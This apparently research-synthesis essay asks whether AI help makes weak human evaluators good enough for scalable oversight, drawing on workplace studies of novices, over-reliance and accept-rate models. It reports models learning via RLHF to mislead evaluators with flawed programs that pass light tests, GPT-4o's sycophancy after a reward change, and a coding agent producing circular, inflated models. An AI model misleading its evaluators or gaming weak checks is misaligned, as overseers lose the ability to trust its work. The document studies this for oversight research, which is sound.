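# Does AI assistance help weak human evaluators enough to make scalable oversight work?

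## What a weak evaluator has to do, and how to tell whether help is enough

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise an AI system that is more capable than its supervisor at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance, even where a model knows important things that its supervisors do not. An older definition, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits to Amodei and colleagues in 2016, is about making the most of limited human oversight. Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" because, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), "scalable" can also suggest covering many inputs. That is a separate problem, because hiring more people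 with the same skills makes it possible to check more easy outputs but may not help with an output that none of them understands.

The evaluator is the person who judges an output, and the evaluated model is the system that produced it. The assistant is an AI system that helps the evaluator. It may be a separate system or the evaluated model itself, explaining its own work.

### Why the judgements matter, and when they fail

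Developers use human judgements both to train models and to test them. In training, roughly as *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of outputs, and the developer trains a second model to imitate their judgements and score outputs in bulk. The ratings measure whether people approved of an output, or probably would have, not whether it is good, so a model trained on them learns whatever gets approval.

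A mild example of this occurred in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User approval also failed as a pre-release test, because the trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, then began to withdraw it within days.

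Most people can recognise flattery once they look for it. It is harder when evaluators cannot recognise the fault at all and have to judge by fluency, confidence and a quick test or two. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that people checking AI-written programs wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each. When the researchers trained a model on a reward that copied this light testing, it learned to write flawed programs that passed such tests. The extent of the problem is disputed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a range of possibilities, from current methods such as RLHF being largely sufficient to nobody being able to effectively oversee a system with superhuman capabilities.

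AI assistance is the obvious remedy, because if a model has surpassed the evaluator, then some AI system has the skill the evaluator lacks and may be able to supply it. An assistant might point out flaws, look up evidence or take over parts of the checking, or two AI systems might argue opposite sides in front of the evaluator, as in debate. But the evaluator is often no better able to check the assistant than to check the model being evaluated. Bowman and colleagues expect any solution to involve getting trustworthy information out of untrustworthy models. According to *Comprehension Audits*, published in October 2026, there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

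### Proofs that a program can check

A strong model's output does not always need a strong evaluator. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument, and it came with no paper in English.

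Nobody had to judge the proof by reading it, which would have been impossible. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several proof checkers, some of them written by third parties in other programming languages, had accepted the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, remarks that these checks do not explain the proof. The draft guide in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. This difficulty in understanding the proof hardly matters for catching errors.

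People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short piece of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this easily. But the same post describes a computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, makes the general point that a checking program still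 depends on a trusted answer key or test.

So a person still has to judge something even here, though far less than 17 million lines. Most work can't be checked this way. Software has tests, but they cover only some cases, and Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, expect that coverage to get worse as problems get harder. No program can settle whether a summary is fair or whether medical advice is sound for a particular patient, so a person has to judge, and it matters how well they do it.

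### Four things "enough" could mean

In a hypothetical case, non-experts judge correctly 60% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with an assistant. The assistant alone is right 80% of the time, and experts are right 90% of the time. Is the help enough?

Help is enough if the evaluator only has to do better than the same kind of person without it. That gain, here 15 points, is the uplift. The researchers Vaccaro and Malone, whose work MIT Sloan describes, call this augmentation.

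The help is not enough if the assisted evaluator has to do better than the AI does alone. A developer who used only the assistant's verdicts would get 80%, five points more than with people involved. When a person and an AI together do better than either does alone, the result is called complementarity, or synergy in Vaccaro and Malone's term. A developer might still want people involved without it, for instance because the assistant's record on ordinary cases does not guarantee its honesty on dangerous ones. That is a separate argument, and it needs evidence that people would catch the dangerous cases.

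A more demanding bar is to come close to expert level. Bowman and colleagues treat expert evaluation as the upper bound on the quality of supervision, and in sandwiching experiments non-experts try to reach it with a model's help. The natural measure is the fraction of the gap closed:

(assisted − unaided) / (expert − unaided)

In the example this is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or one half. Research that trains strong models on labels from weak ones uses the same kind of fraction. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, which comes from Burns and colleagues, as the strong model's gain over its weak supervisor divided by the gain it would have made with correct labels. The fraction needs careful handling, because non-experts in the example who simply repeated the assistant's verdicts would have closed two-thirds of the gap, more than those who thought about them.

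Finally, the help might have to keep working as the capability gap between the evaluated model and the unaided evaluator grows. Scalable oversight is meant to meet this standard, and success with one model shows only that the help works at one size of gap. In 2025 work cited by *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Engels and colleagues study how the probability of successful oversight changes with that gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists extra computing power for the overseer and debate between capable systems among the common approaches, but adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems. Expert performance also stops being a usable benchmark when it is most needed, because by then the model has surpassed the experts too.

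### What an accuracy score hides

Repeating the assistant's verdicts does well in the invented example because the assistant is mostly right. A little arithmetic shows how general the trouble is. Let p be the share of the evaluated model's outputs that are right. Let h be the rate at which the evaluator accepts right outputs, and f the rate at which the evaluator accepts wrong ones. The evaluator judges correctly by accepting a right output or rejecting a wrong one, so

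accuracy = p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The term 1 − f is the error-catching rate, the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects.

At p = 0.75, an evaluator who accepts everything accepts 75 right outputs and 25 wrong ones out of 100. An evaluator who checks, accepting 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, accepts 60 right outputs and 10 wrong ones.

| | Accepts everything (h = 1, f = 1) | Checks (h = 0.8, f = 0.4) |
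|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 0% | 60% |
| Accepted outputs that are right | 75% | 86% |
| h − f | 0 | 0.4 |

Nobody could tell the two apart by accuracy. As the model improves, deference scores better relative to checking. At p = 0.95, accepting everything scores 95% and checking scores 79%, although the evaluator who checks still catches 60% of the errors. To score higher than deference, that evaluator would have to reject more wrong outputs than right ones, which leaves very little room for false alarms when 19 outputs in 20 are right.

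An evaluator over-relies on the AI when they accept a wrong answer and would have done better alone, and under-relies on it when they reject a right answer. A high f does not by itself prove over-reliance, because the evaluator might have missed the same errors without help. Showing over-reliance also requires the unaided rate, which many studies that report a gain in accuracy leave out.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 safety-related items, with and without help, and took the most common answer of three raters on each. In one condition, Google's model Gemini split the task into parts and filled in suggested answers, which the raters could edit. Accuracy in this condition was 64.5%, compared with 62.5% without help and 63.4% for Gemini alone. On average, then, the assisted raters met the two lower standards,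 doing better than unaided raters and better than the AI alone. But on the items that Gemini got wrong, the raters were right 21.8% of the time with help and 36.2% without. The average still rose because help raised their accuracy by 11.5 points on the items that Gemini got right, which made up nearly two-thirds of the total.

The other form of help was a shortlist of candidate answers from Anthropic's model Sonnet. With the shortlist, overall accuracy fell to 61.7%, and accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for AI agents as unsafe with no help, 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks and 81.2% with the shortlist. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions do not isolate the effect of the help, but the results are still hard to read as an improvement in oversight.

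### Why training needs the evaluator who checks

As a source of training signal, an evaluator who accepts everything is worthless. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several responses to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response wins approval, none is above average, and the update has no direction. With the evaluator who checks, a right response earns the reward with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. The difference, h − f, is what moves the model. Rad and colleagues work this out exactly. If b is the share of wrong responses, then in the simplest case

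rate of change of b = −η · (h − f)/σ · b²(1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards. When h − f is positive, wrong responses die out, and errors by the evaluator mostly just slow this down. At zero there is no systematic change. Below zero the wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained a small language model on Python tasks and corrupted the rewards on purpose.

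An evaluator with h above f may still not be good enough, because the equation assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of approval, and real evaluators accept some errors more readily than others. Suppose f is 0.4 because the evaluator always accepts the most plausible 40% of wrong outputs and always rejects the rest. If h is 0.8, those plausible errors are approved every time and right outputs only 80% of the time, so training will favour the errors, even though h − f is still 0.4 on average.

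The rates can also change during training, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge. Wen and colleagues measured this with evaluators who had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text. After RLHF, the model's correctness had barely improved, but the evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another.

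Testing also depends on h − f. A developer who tests a model on human judgements sees only the share of outputs that the evaluator accepts, which is p·h + (1 − p)f. An evaluator who accepts everything gives every model 100%. The evaluator who checks gives 70% to a model that is right 75% of the time and 74% to one that is right 85% of the time. This ranks the two models correctly, but it shows a gap of 4 percentage points when the true gap is 10.

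### The argument from the workplace

Studies of AI at work seem encouraging for weak evaluators, because novices often gain the most. This narrows the gap between weak and strong workers, an effect known as skill compression. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a leading example in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found evidence consistent with an AI system spreading the practices of capable support agents to less skilled ones.

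This supports a serious argument that if AI can bring a novice near the level of an experienced worker at doing a job, it should bring the novice at least as near at supervising an AI that does the job. AI most helps people who resemble the weak evaluator. It appears to work by giving them know-how, and knowing what a good answer looks like should help them judge answers as well as write them. Workers with an AI tool already judge its suggestions, since they can take, change or ignore each one. Judging should also be easier than doing the job, since many people who could not write a good contract can tell that a bad one leaves out the price.

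AI that helps novices produce work may not help them judge it. Suppose a novice is right half the time, and an expert and an AI are each right 75% of the time. If both people accept whatever the AI suggests, both score 75%. The novice gains 25 points and the expert gains nothing, so the gap between them closes even though neither catches any of the AI's errors. We would therefore expect the narrowing seen in workplaces whether AI had made novices better judges or they had just learned to accept its suggestions.

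Accepting an AI's suggestions at work may be sensible, because they are good on the whole and a manager or an annoyed customer will catch some of the bad ones. An evaluator in scalable oversight has nobody to catch the errors they miss. Better-looking work also doesn't guarantee better results. At Alibaba, AI improved the service interaction but not how often the underlying problems got solved. To tell better judgement from acceptance, a study has to record what people did when the AI was wrong, and whether those with help rejected more of its bad outputs than those without.

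## Customer-support agents and office writers: novices gain the most

The best-known evidence of skill compression comes from the help desk of a large software company. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 of its agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered US small-business owners' technical questions by chat. The chats averaged 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. In late 2020 the company began giving agents a tool built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. During chats, the tool suggested replies, which agents could send, edit or ignore, and provided links to technical documents.

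Only two people ran the training sessions and the budget was limited, so agents on the same team started in different months. In October 2020 about 5% of the average team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70% did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare how an agent's work changed on getting the tool with how other agents' work changed over the same months. They estimated

yᵢₜ = δₜ + αᵢ + β·AIᵢₜ + γ·Xᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

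where y is the number of problems that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ takes out whatever affected everyone that month, such as tax season, α takes out lasting differences between agents, and X allows for time in the job. AI equals 1 once the agent has the tool, so β is the tool's effect. Managers decided who went first, which makes this weaker than a randomised trial, because they might have favoured agents who were about to improve anyway. But the estimate did not shrink when the researchers relied on the date when an agent's team first got the tool instead of the agent's own date.

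With AI assistance, agents resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, an increase of 15%. Nearly all of the gain came from speed, as chats got 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems resolved rose from 82% by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction did not change.

The weakest and newest agents gained the most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got the tool. With it, the bottom fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 problems per hour, and those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. The weaker agents' quality also improved,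 but in the top fifth, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts.

### How expert practice reached the novices

The tool's supplier had trained it on the company's own past chats, labelled with how long each took and whether it solved the problem, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. Good agents do things that nobody had written down as rules, such as asking more questions before proposing a fix so that they don't solve the wrong problem. A model trained on their chats can reproduce some of this. The tool therefore showed novices something like what a good agent would have typed, but mostly showed good agents what they already did, which would explain why novices gained the most.

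The agents' messages give some support to this account. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the writing of strong and weak agents was, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity stayed at 0.55 among agents without the tool but rose to 0.61 among those with it, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. The rise is larger than it looks, since a strong agent's own messages from before and after the tool arrived scored only 0.67 against each other. The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive", because a change in what customers asked about could also change what agents wrote. Novices who simply send the suggestions will also write more like experts, because the model was trained on experts, so the rise in similarity doesn't show that novices have learned to ask the right questions themselves.

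The tool also helped most on topics that agents had little experience with but the model had enough data on. It cut chat length by about 10% for the most common topics, 14% for moderately rare ones and 11% for the rarest. The tool made no suggestion when the supplier had too few past chats on a topic.

AI assistance that passes know-how from experts to novices could plausibly lift a weak evaluator towards the level of the best human evaluators, provided that somebody has collected the experts' good judgements. But it can't help in this way with hard cases once the evaluated model is better than the experts too, because their judgements of those cases are then not worth copying.

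### Better writers or borrowed text

The gap between weaker and stronger workers also narrows in office writing, where researchers looked at what people did with the AI's text. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers, in early 2023, when only about a third of them had ever used ChatGPT. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and learned that they could use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of a sign-up. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results from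 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

People with ChatGPT took 11 minutes less than the control group's average of 27, and their mean grade was 4.5, compared with 3.8. Those who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points, while those who had done well kept their grades and saved about ten minutes. In the control group, writers who scored one point higher on the first task scored 0.41 points higher on the second, but with ChatGPT the difference was only 0.14 points.

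Pasting alone could account for nearly all of this narrowing. About 80% of the ChatGPT group used the tool on the second task. If their grades no longer depended on their own skill at all, and the other 20% worked as before, a one-point lead on the first task would predict a lead of about 0.2 × 0.41 = 0.08 points on the second. That is within the margin of error of Noy and Zhang's estimate.

Their records of what people did suggest that this is roughly what happened. A third of the group said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but these people were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of their changes were superficial. Time spent after pasting was unrelated to the grade. When Noy and Zhang gave the graders raw ChatGPT output, it did as well as the work of the people who had used ChatGPT,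 so there was uplift but no complementarity. In their evidence review *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) call this use of ChatGPT "passive pasting" and think it may explain much of the levelling in simple writing tasks.

People within one firm or profession are also fairly alike, because employers have already selected them. To study a wider gap, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina in late 2025 for *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* The less educated group had finished high school but had not completed half of a further degree. The more educated group had completed more than half. Everyone received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, with a report containing text, a figure and a table. They had to answer three diagnostic questions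 and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which already had the report. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the task without an assistant.

| | Less educated, no AI | Less educated, with AI | More educated, no AI | More educated, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Found the root cause | 50% | 84% | 65% | 88% |
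| Follow-up score, AI removed | 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average of the less educated people without AI. On the main task, the assistant cut the education gap by about three-quarters, from 0.55 to 0.14. Less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it. Here too, many of those who used the assistant copied its text into their answer in full (70% of the less educated and 60% of the more educated). But the assistant raised scores for content about as much as scores for writing.

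The gap shrank when people used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, but the tasks and the people changed along with the models, so these results do not establish a trend. Cruces and colleagues did not test a model later than GPT-4.1, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. They warn that the equalising effect could weaken or reverse as AI improves. It could also get stronger on tasks like theirs, since a better model would give everyone a better answer to paste.

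### What people kept when the AI was gone

Novices at the help desk seem to have learned from the AI rather than only passing on its words. The tool sometimes went down for minutes or hours, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The benefit was small after a month of use and clearer after three months, and it appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

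This is the best evidence in any of these studies that novices learned something rather than merely accepted suggestions, but it is weak. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and agents may have faced different kinds of chat during them. The researchers also had no record of which chats ended with the problem solved, so they could measure only how long each one took. An agent who had learned brisk, confident phrasing from the tool would finish sooner whether or not the customer's problem was solved.

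The follow-up questions in Argentina tested understanding more directly, but only minutes later. Less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations. All of that gain came from a question that asked for the root cause of the problem, and the assistant might just have told them the answer. They did no better on two multiple-choice questions, about the figure and a fact in the report.

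Cruces and colleagues also looked at people who had asked the assistant for help with much of the task, and compared those who spent longer than the median time on it with those who spent less. The slower group scored 1.88 on the task and the faster group 1.97, which is no real difference, but on the follow-up, without the assistant, the slower group scored 0.73 and the faster group 0.07. A boss reading the emails from the task could therefore not have told which employees understood the problem. People chose how long to spend, so some of the follow-up gap may reflect existing differences between them, although the pattern held after adjusting for education, age and work experience.

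### Who checked the work

In all three studies, someone or something other than the novice judged the work. At the help desk, customers rated the service and the company tracked whether problems got solved. In the writing experiment, paid professionals graded the texts. In the Argentine study, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini graded each answer ten times against a detailed rubric, and its grades closely matched those of two economics students who graded a tenth of the answers by hand. These are reasonable measures of how good the work was, but they don't measure whether the person who submitted it could judge its quality.

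The support agents exercised some judgement, since they adopted only 38% of the suggestions they saw. But the study did not record which suggestions were right, so we cannot tell whether agents rejected the worst ones, as a good evaluator would, or rejected suggestions at random. The limited evidence does not suggest skilled filtering. The fifth of agents who followed suggestions least gained about 10% in productivity, while the fifth who followed them most gained close to 25%, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The behaviour of the best agents is stronger evidence. They should have been the most able to recognise a suggestion worse than their own reply, yet they increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else while the quality of their chats slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have been over-relying on the tool, because sending an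 adequate reply takes less effort than writing a better one.

Noy and Zhang's writing tasks did not require precise factual accuracy, partly because checking facts in open-ended research would have exceeded their budget for graders. That was a sensible choice for measuring productivity, but it left out factual errors, the kind a weak evaluator is most likely to miss in a model's fluent writing.

*Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) offers an explanation for why novices did so well under these conditions. The paper defines "judgement burden" as the expertise a person needs to tell usable AI output from unusable output. On this account, AI narrows performance gaps when its output is reliably good or someone has screened it first. When users have to screen the output themselves, AI can widen those gaps, as it did among Kenyan entrepreneurs who had to choose which AI advice to act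 on, or do harm, as it did to management consultants on a task beyond the AI's abilities. The help-desk tool fits the first case, since its supplier had trained it on successful chats and it made no suggestions on topics it had little data about.

Dang and Nguyen's own study took place in a first-year economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked and corrected AI-made podcasts and study guides before students saw them. About three-quarters of the average gain in marks came from the bottom fifth of the mark distribution. They acknowledge that extra study material might have helped weak students most even without the checking. But if they are right that the checking mattered, the result counts against the argument from the workplace, because an evaluator in scalable oversight has to check the AI's output, as the tutor did.

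Weak students have fared worse when nobody checked the AI's answers for them. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a study by Kim and Moon in which Korean university students did worse on mathematics problems when they worked with ChatGPT. Performance fell most among the weaker students, who could not tell ChatGPT's plausible wrong answers from right ones.

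## Consultants, shop owners and coding-agent users: gains that depend on judging the output

Management consultants did better with AI on one set of tasks and worse on another, although both resembled their everyday work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment, run in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Everyone first did a task without AI as a baseline. They were then randomly assigned to continue without AI, to use OpenAI's GPT-4, or to use GPT-4 after a short training in how to prompt it. As an incentive, the top fifth of performers won recognition that could raise their bonuses.

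About half of the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and answered 18 questions about it, from dividing up the market to drafting a press release. The researchers had first checked that GPT-4 answered such questions well from simple prompts. On a scale of 1 to 10, answers averaged 4.4 without AI, 5.7 with GPT-4 and 5.9 with GPT-4 and training. Business students graded the answers, and footwear designers who regraded them found even larger gains, so the students were probably not just swayed by fluent prose.

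According to the 2023 working paper, consultants who scored below average at baseline improved on their own scores by 43%, and those who scored above average improved by 17%. These figures probably overstate how much AI narrowed the gap between the two groups. People who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next, and baseline scores only weakly predicted later ones here. Among consultants in the same condition, someone who scored one point higher at baseline scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe questions. Low scorers would therefore have gained some ground on high scorers without any AI.

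### When the AI was wrong

The other half of the consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. They had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes from interviews with company insiders that contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even when given the instructions and all the material.

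| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because the group without AI shows how well the consultants would have done alone. Of the consultants who would have been right without AI, at least one in six got the answer wrong when using GPT-4, as did nearly three in ten when they also had the training. The training may have made people more willing to trust the tool, although the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

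The coherence scores suggest that AI makes such work harder to judge. The people who gave the scores did not know the right recommendation, much like an evaluator who can follow an argument but can't solve the problem. They gave higher scores to the groups that were wrong more often. Wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 without AI and roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points more with it, which put them above the 6.0 average for right recommendations written without AI.

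Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested only one task of this kind, and they picked it because GPT-4 failed at it. A model from late 2026 might well solve it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. It shows only that many able people, working in their own field and with money at stake, did not notice when AI misled them.

### Shop owners choosing among suggestions

The consultants' AI was either good at the task or misleading, but someone who asks an AI how to run a business gets a mixture of good and bad ideas. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, with businesses ranging from poultry farms to internet cafés. A randomly chosen half got a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half got a standard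 business guide so that both groups were offered help, though almost nobody mentioned the guide afterwards. The researchers asked about profits and revenue three times before the assistant was introduced and four times in the two months after.

On average the assistant had no detectable effect. But in the published version of the study, owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse because of it, and those above the median may have gained over 15%. The loss is better established (p < 0.01) than the gain (p = 0.07), and the appendix reports a p-value of 0.01 for the difference between the two groups.

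Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the messages. Weak and strong owners sent similar numbers of questions on similar topics and got similar advice. A machine-learning model trained on the questions did no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups. The groups differed in what they did next. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weak owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. A price cut loses money unless it brings in enough extra sales. Strong owners with the assistant more often described changes that suited their particular business, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts.

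The researchers conclude that strong owners were better at choosing and carrying out the useful suggestions among the roughly two dozen the average owner received. They think earlier experiments found the opposite pattern because those experiments used narrow tasks on which the AI's suggestions were nearly all good or nearly all bad, so users had little to choose between. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need some expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches might supply it.

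I trust the difference in results more than this explanation of it. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, and nobody graded the suggestions, so we don't know whether discounts were bad advice for the owners who tried them. Strong owners may also have had more cash or more loyal customers, which would have helped them carry out a good idea even if they were no better at recognising one.

### Why weak users gain more unless they judge worse

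A simple model shows what it takes for AI to widen a gap. Suppose a person working alone is right with probability u, and the AI is right with probability a. The person takes the AI's answer with probability h when it is right and f when it is wrong, and otherwise gives their own. If their own answer is equally likely to be right in either case, the AI changes their accuracy by

gain = a·h·(1 − u) − (1 − a)·f·u

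The term a·h·(1 − u) is the gain from the AI's right answers replacing people's wrong ones, and (1 − a)·f·u is the loss from its wrong answers replacing their right ones. Weak people have more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to lose, so if everyone judged the AI equally well, the weak would always gain more than the strong, or lose less, however bad the AI was. In this model, the gap between them can widen only if strong people judge the AI better.

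Suppose novices are right 50% of the time alone and accept 90% of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Experts are right 80% of the time alone and accept 90% of its right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones.

| | Novices | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| AI that is right 90% of the time | 86% | 95% | 9 points |
| AI that is right 40% of the time | 41% | 82% | 41 points |

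The good AI narrows the gap between weak and strong users and the bad AI widens it, even though the people and their judgement are the same. In both cases the novices reject only one wrong answer in ten. A widening gap, unlike a narrowing one, is therefore some evidence that weak users judge the AI worse than strong users do.

### Novices and experts with a coding agent

Coding agents write and run code themselves, which leaves their users with a lot to judge. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with the company's agent, Claude Code, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

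Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. Verified success meant that the user achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. In sessions that hit trouble, such as errors or repeated failed attempts, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. This gap is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio is larger, at nearly four to one instead of about two to one. Novices also gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. We would expect this pattern if expertise helps people recover when the AI goes wrong.

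Knowledge of the problem mattered more than programming skill. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise came between novice and intermediate level. This is encouraging for oversight because evaluators with a working knowledge of a field are easier to find or train than experts are to find.

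The data are observational, though, and a model rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. The two ratings partly overlap because the model took what users asked Claude to verify as one sign of expertise. A user who asked for tests could therefore look more expert and also produce the evidence required for verified success. A session that went badly could also make its user look less expert. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and the user's broad occupation, but this doesn't remove the overlap. The more expert users still did better on a looser measure that doesn't require hard evidence, with at least partial success in 91–92% of sessions, compared with 77% for less expert users.

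Anthropic's analysis also has no comparison group working without Claude, so it shows who succeeds with the agent, not who gains most from it. A novice who could never have written the program alone may gain more from a 15% chance of success than an expert gains from a 33% chance.

### Finished work that was not valid

Anthropic could not see whether the code worked well in use. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) graded the work themselves, but they studied only 20 people. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company, and they thought aloud while using a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, a task the company had used in hiring data scientists.

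The instructions pointed out that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute, for instance by deciding which patterns of behaviour would count as leaving. Unless participants intervened, the agent computed this substitute from some of the measurements it then used to predict it. The resulting model scored about 90% accuracy or more, but only because it was recovering a formula the agent had made up. Of the 15 participants who got a trained model, 11 submitted one with this fault.

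People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce an invalid solution. Novices' work was about 15% more complete than experts' but scored lower for validity (50% versus 59%). Participants who could explain their own solution well when asked had completed, on average, 30% of what the task required, while those who could not had completed 76%. Only two experts and no novices noticed the circularity in their model.

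Expertise didn't help people who didn't check the agent's work. Three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding, and they had mostly left the agent to work by itself. One of them had handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. People who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work felt much more confident in what they produced, but their work was no better.

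Ma and colleagues offer these results as hypotheses because they had so few participants, and the difference in validity is too small to rely on. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 drafted the grades, and two people with data-science expertise checked them. They corrected 15 of the 160 scores, mostly on the item about circularity, which the AI grader had sometimes missed. A novice evaluator who relied on such an assistant could therefore miss the circularity that the agent tended to introduce.

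### Whether people learn to check

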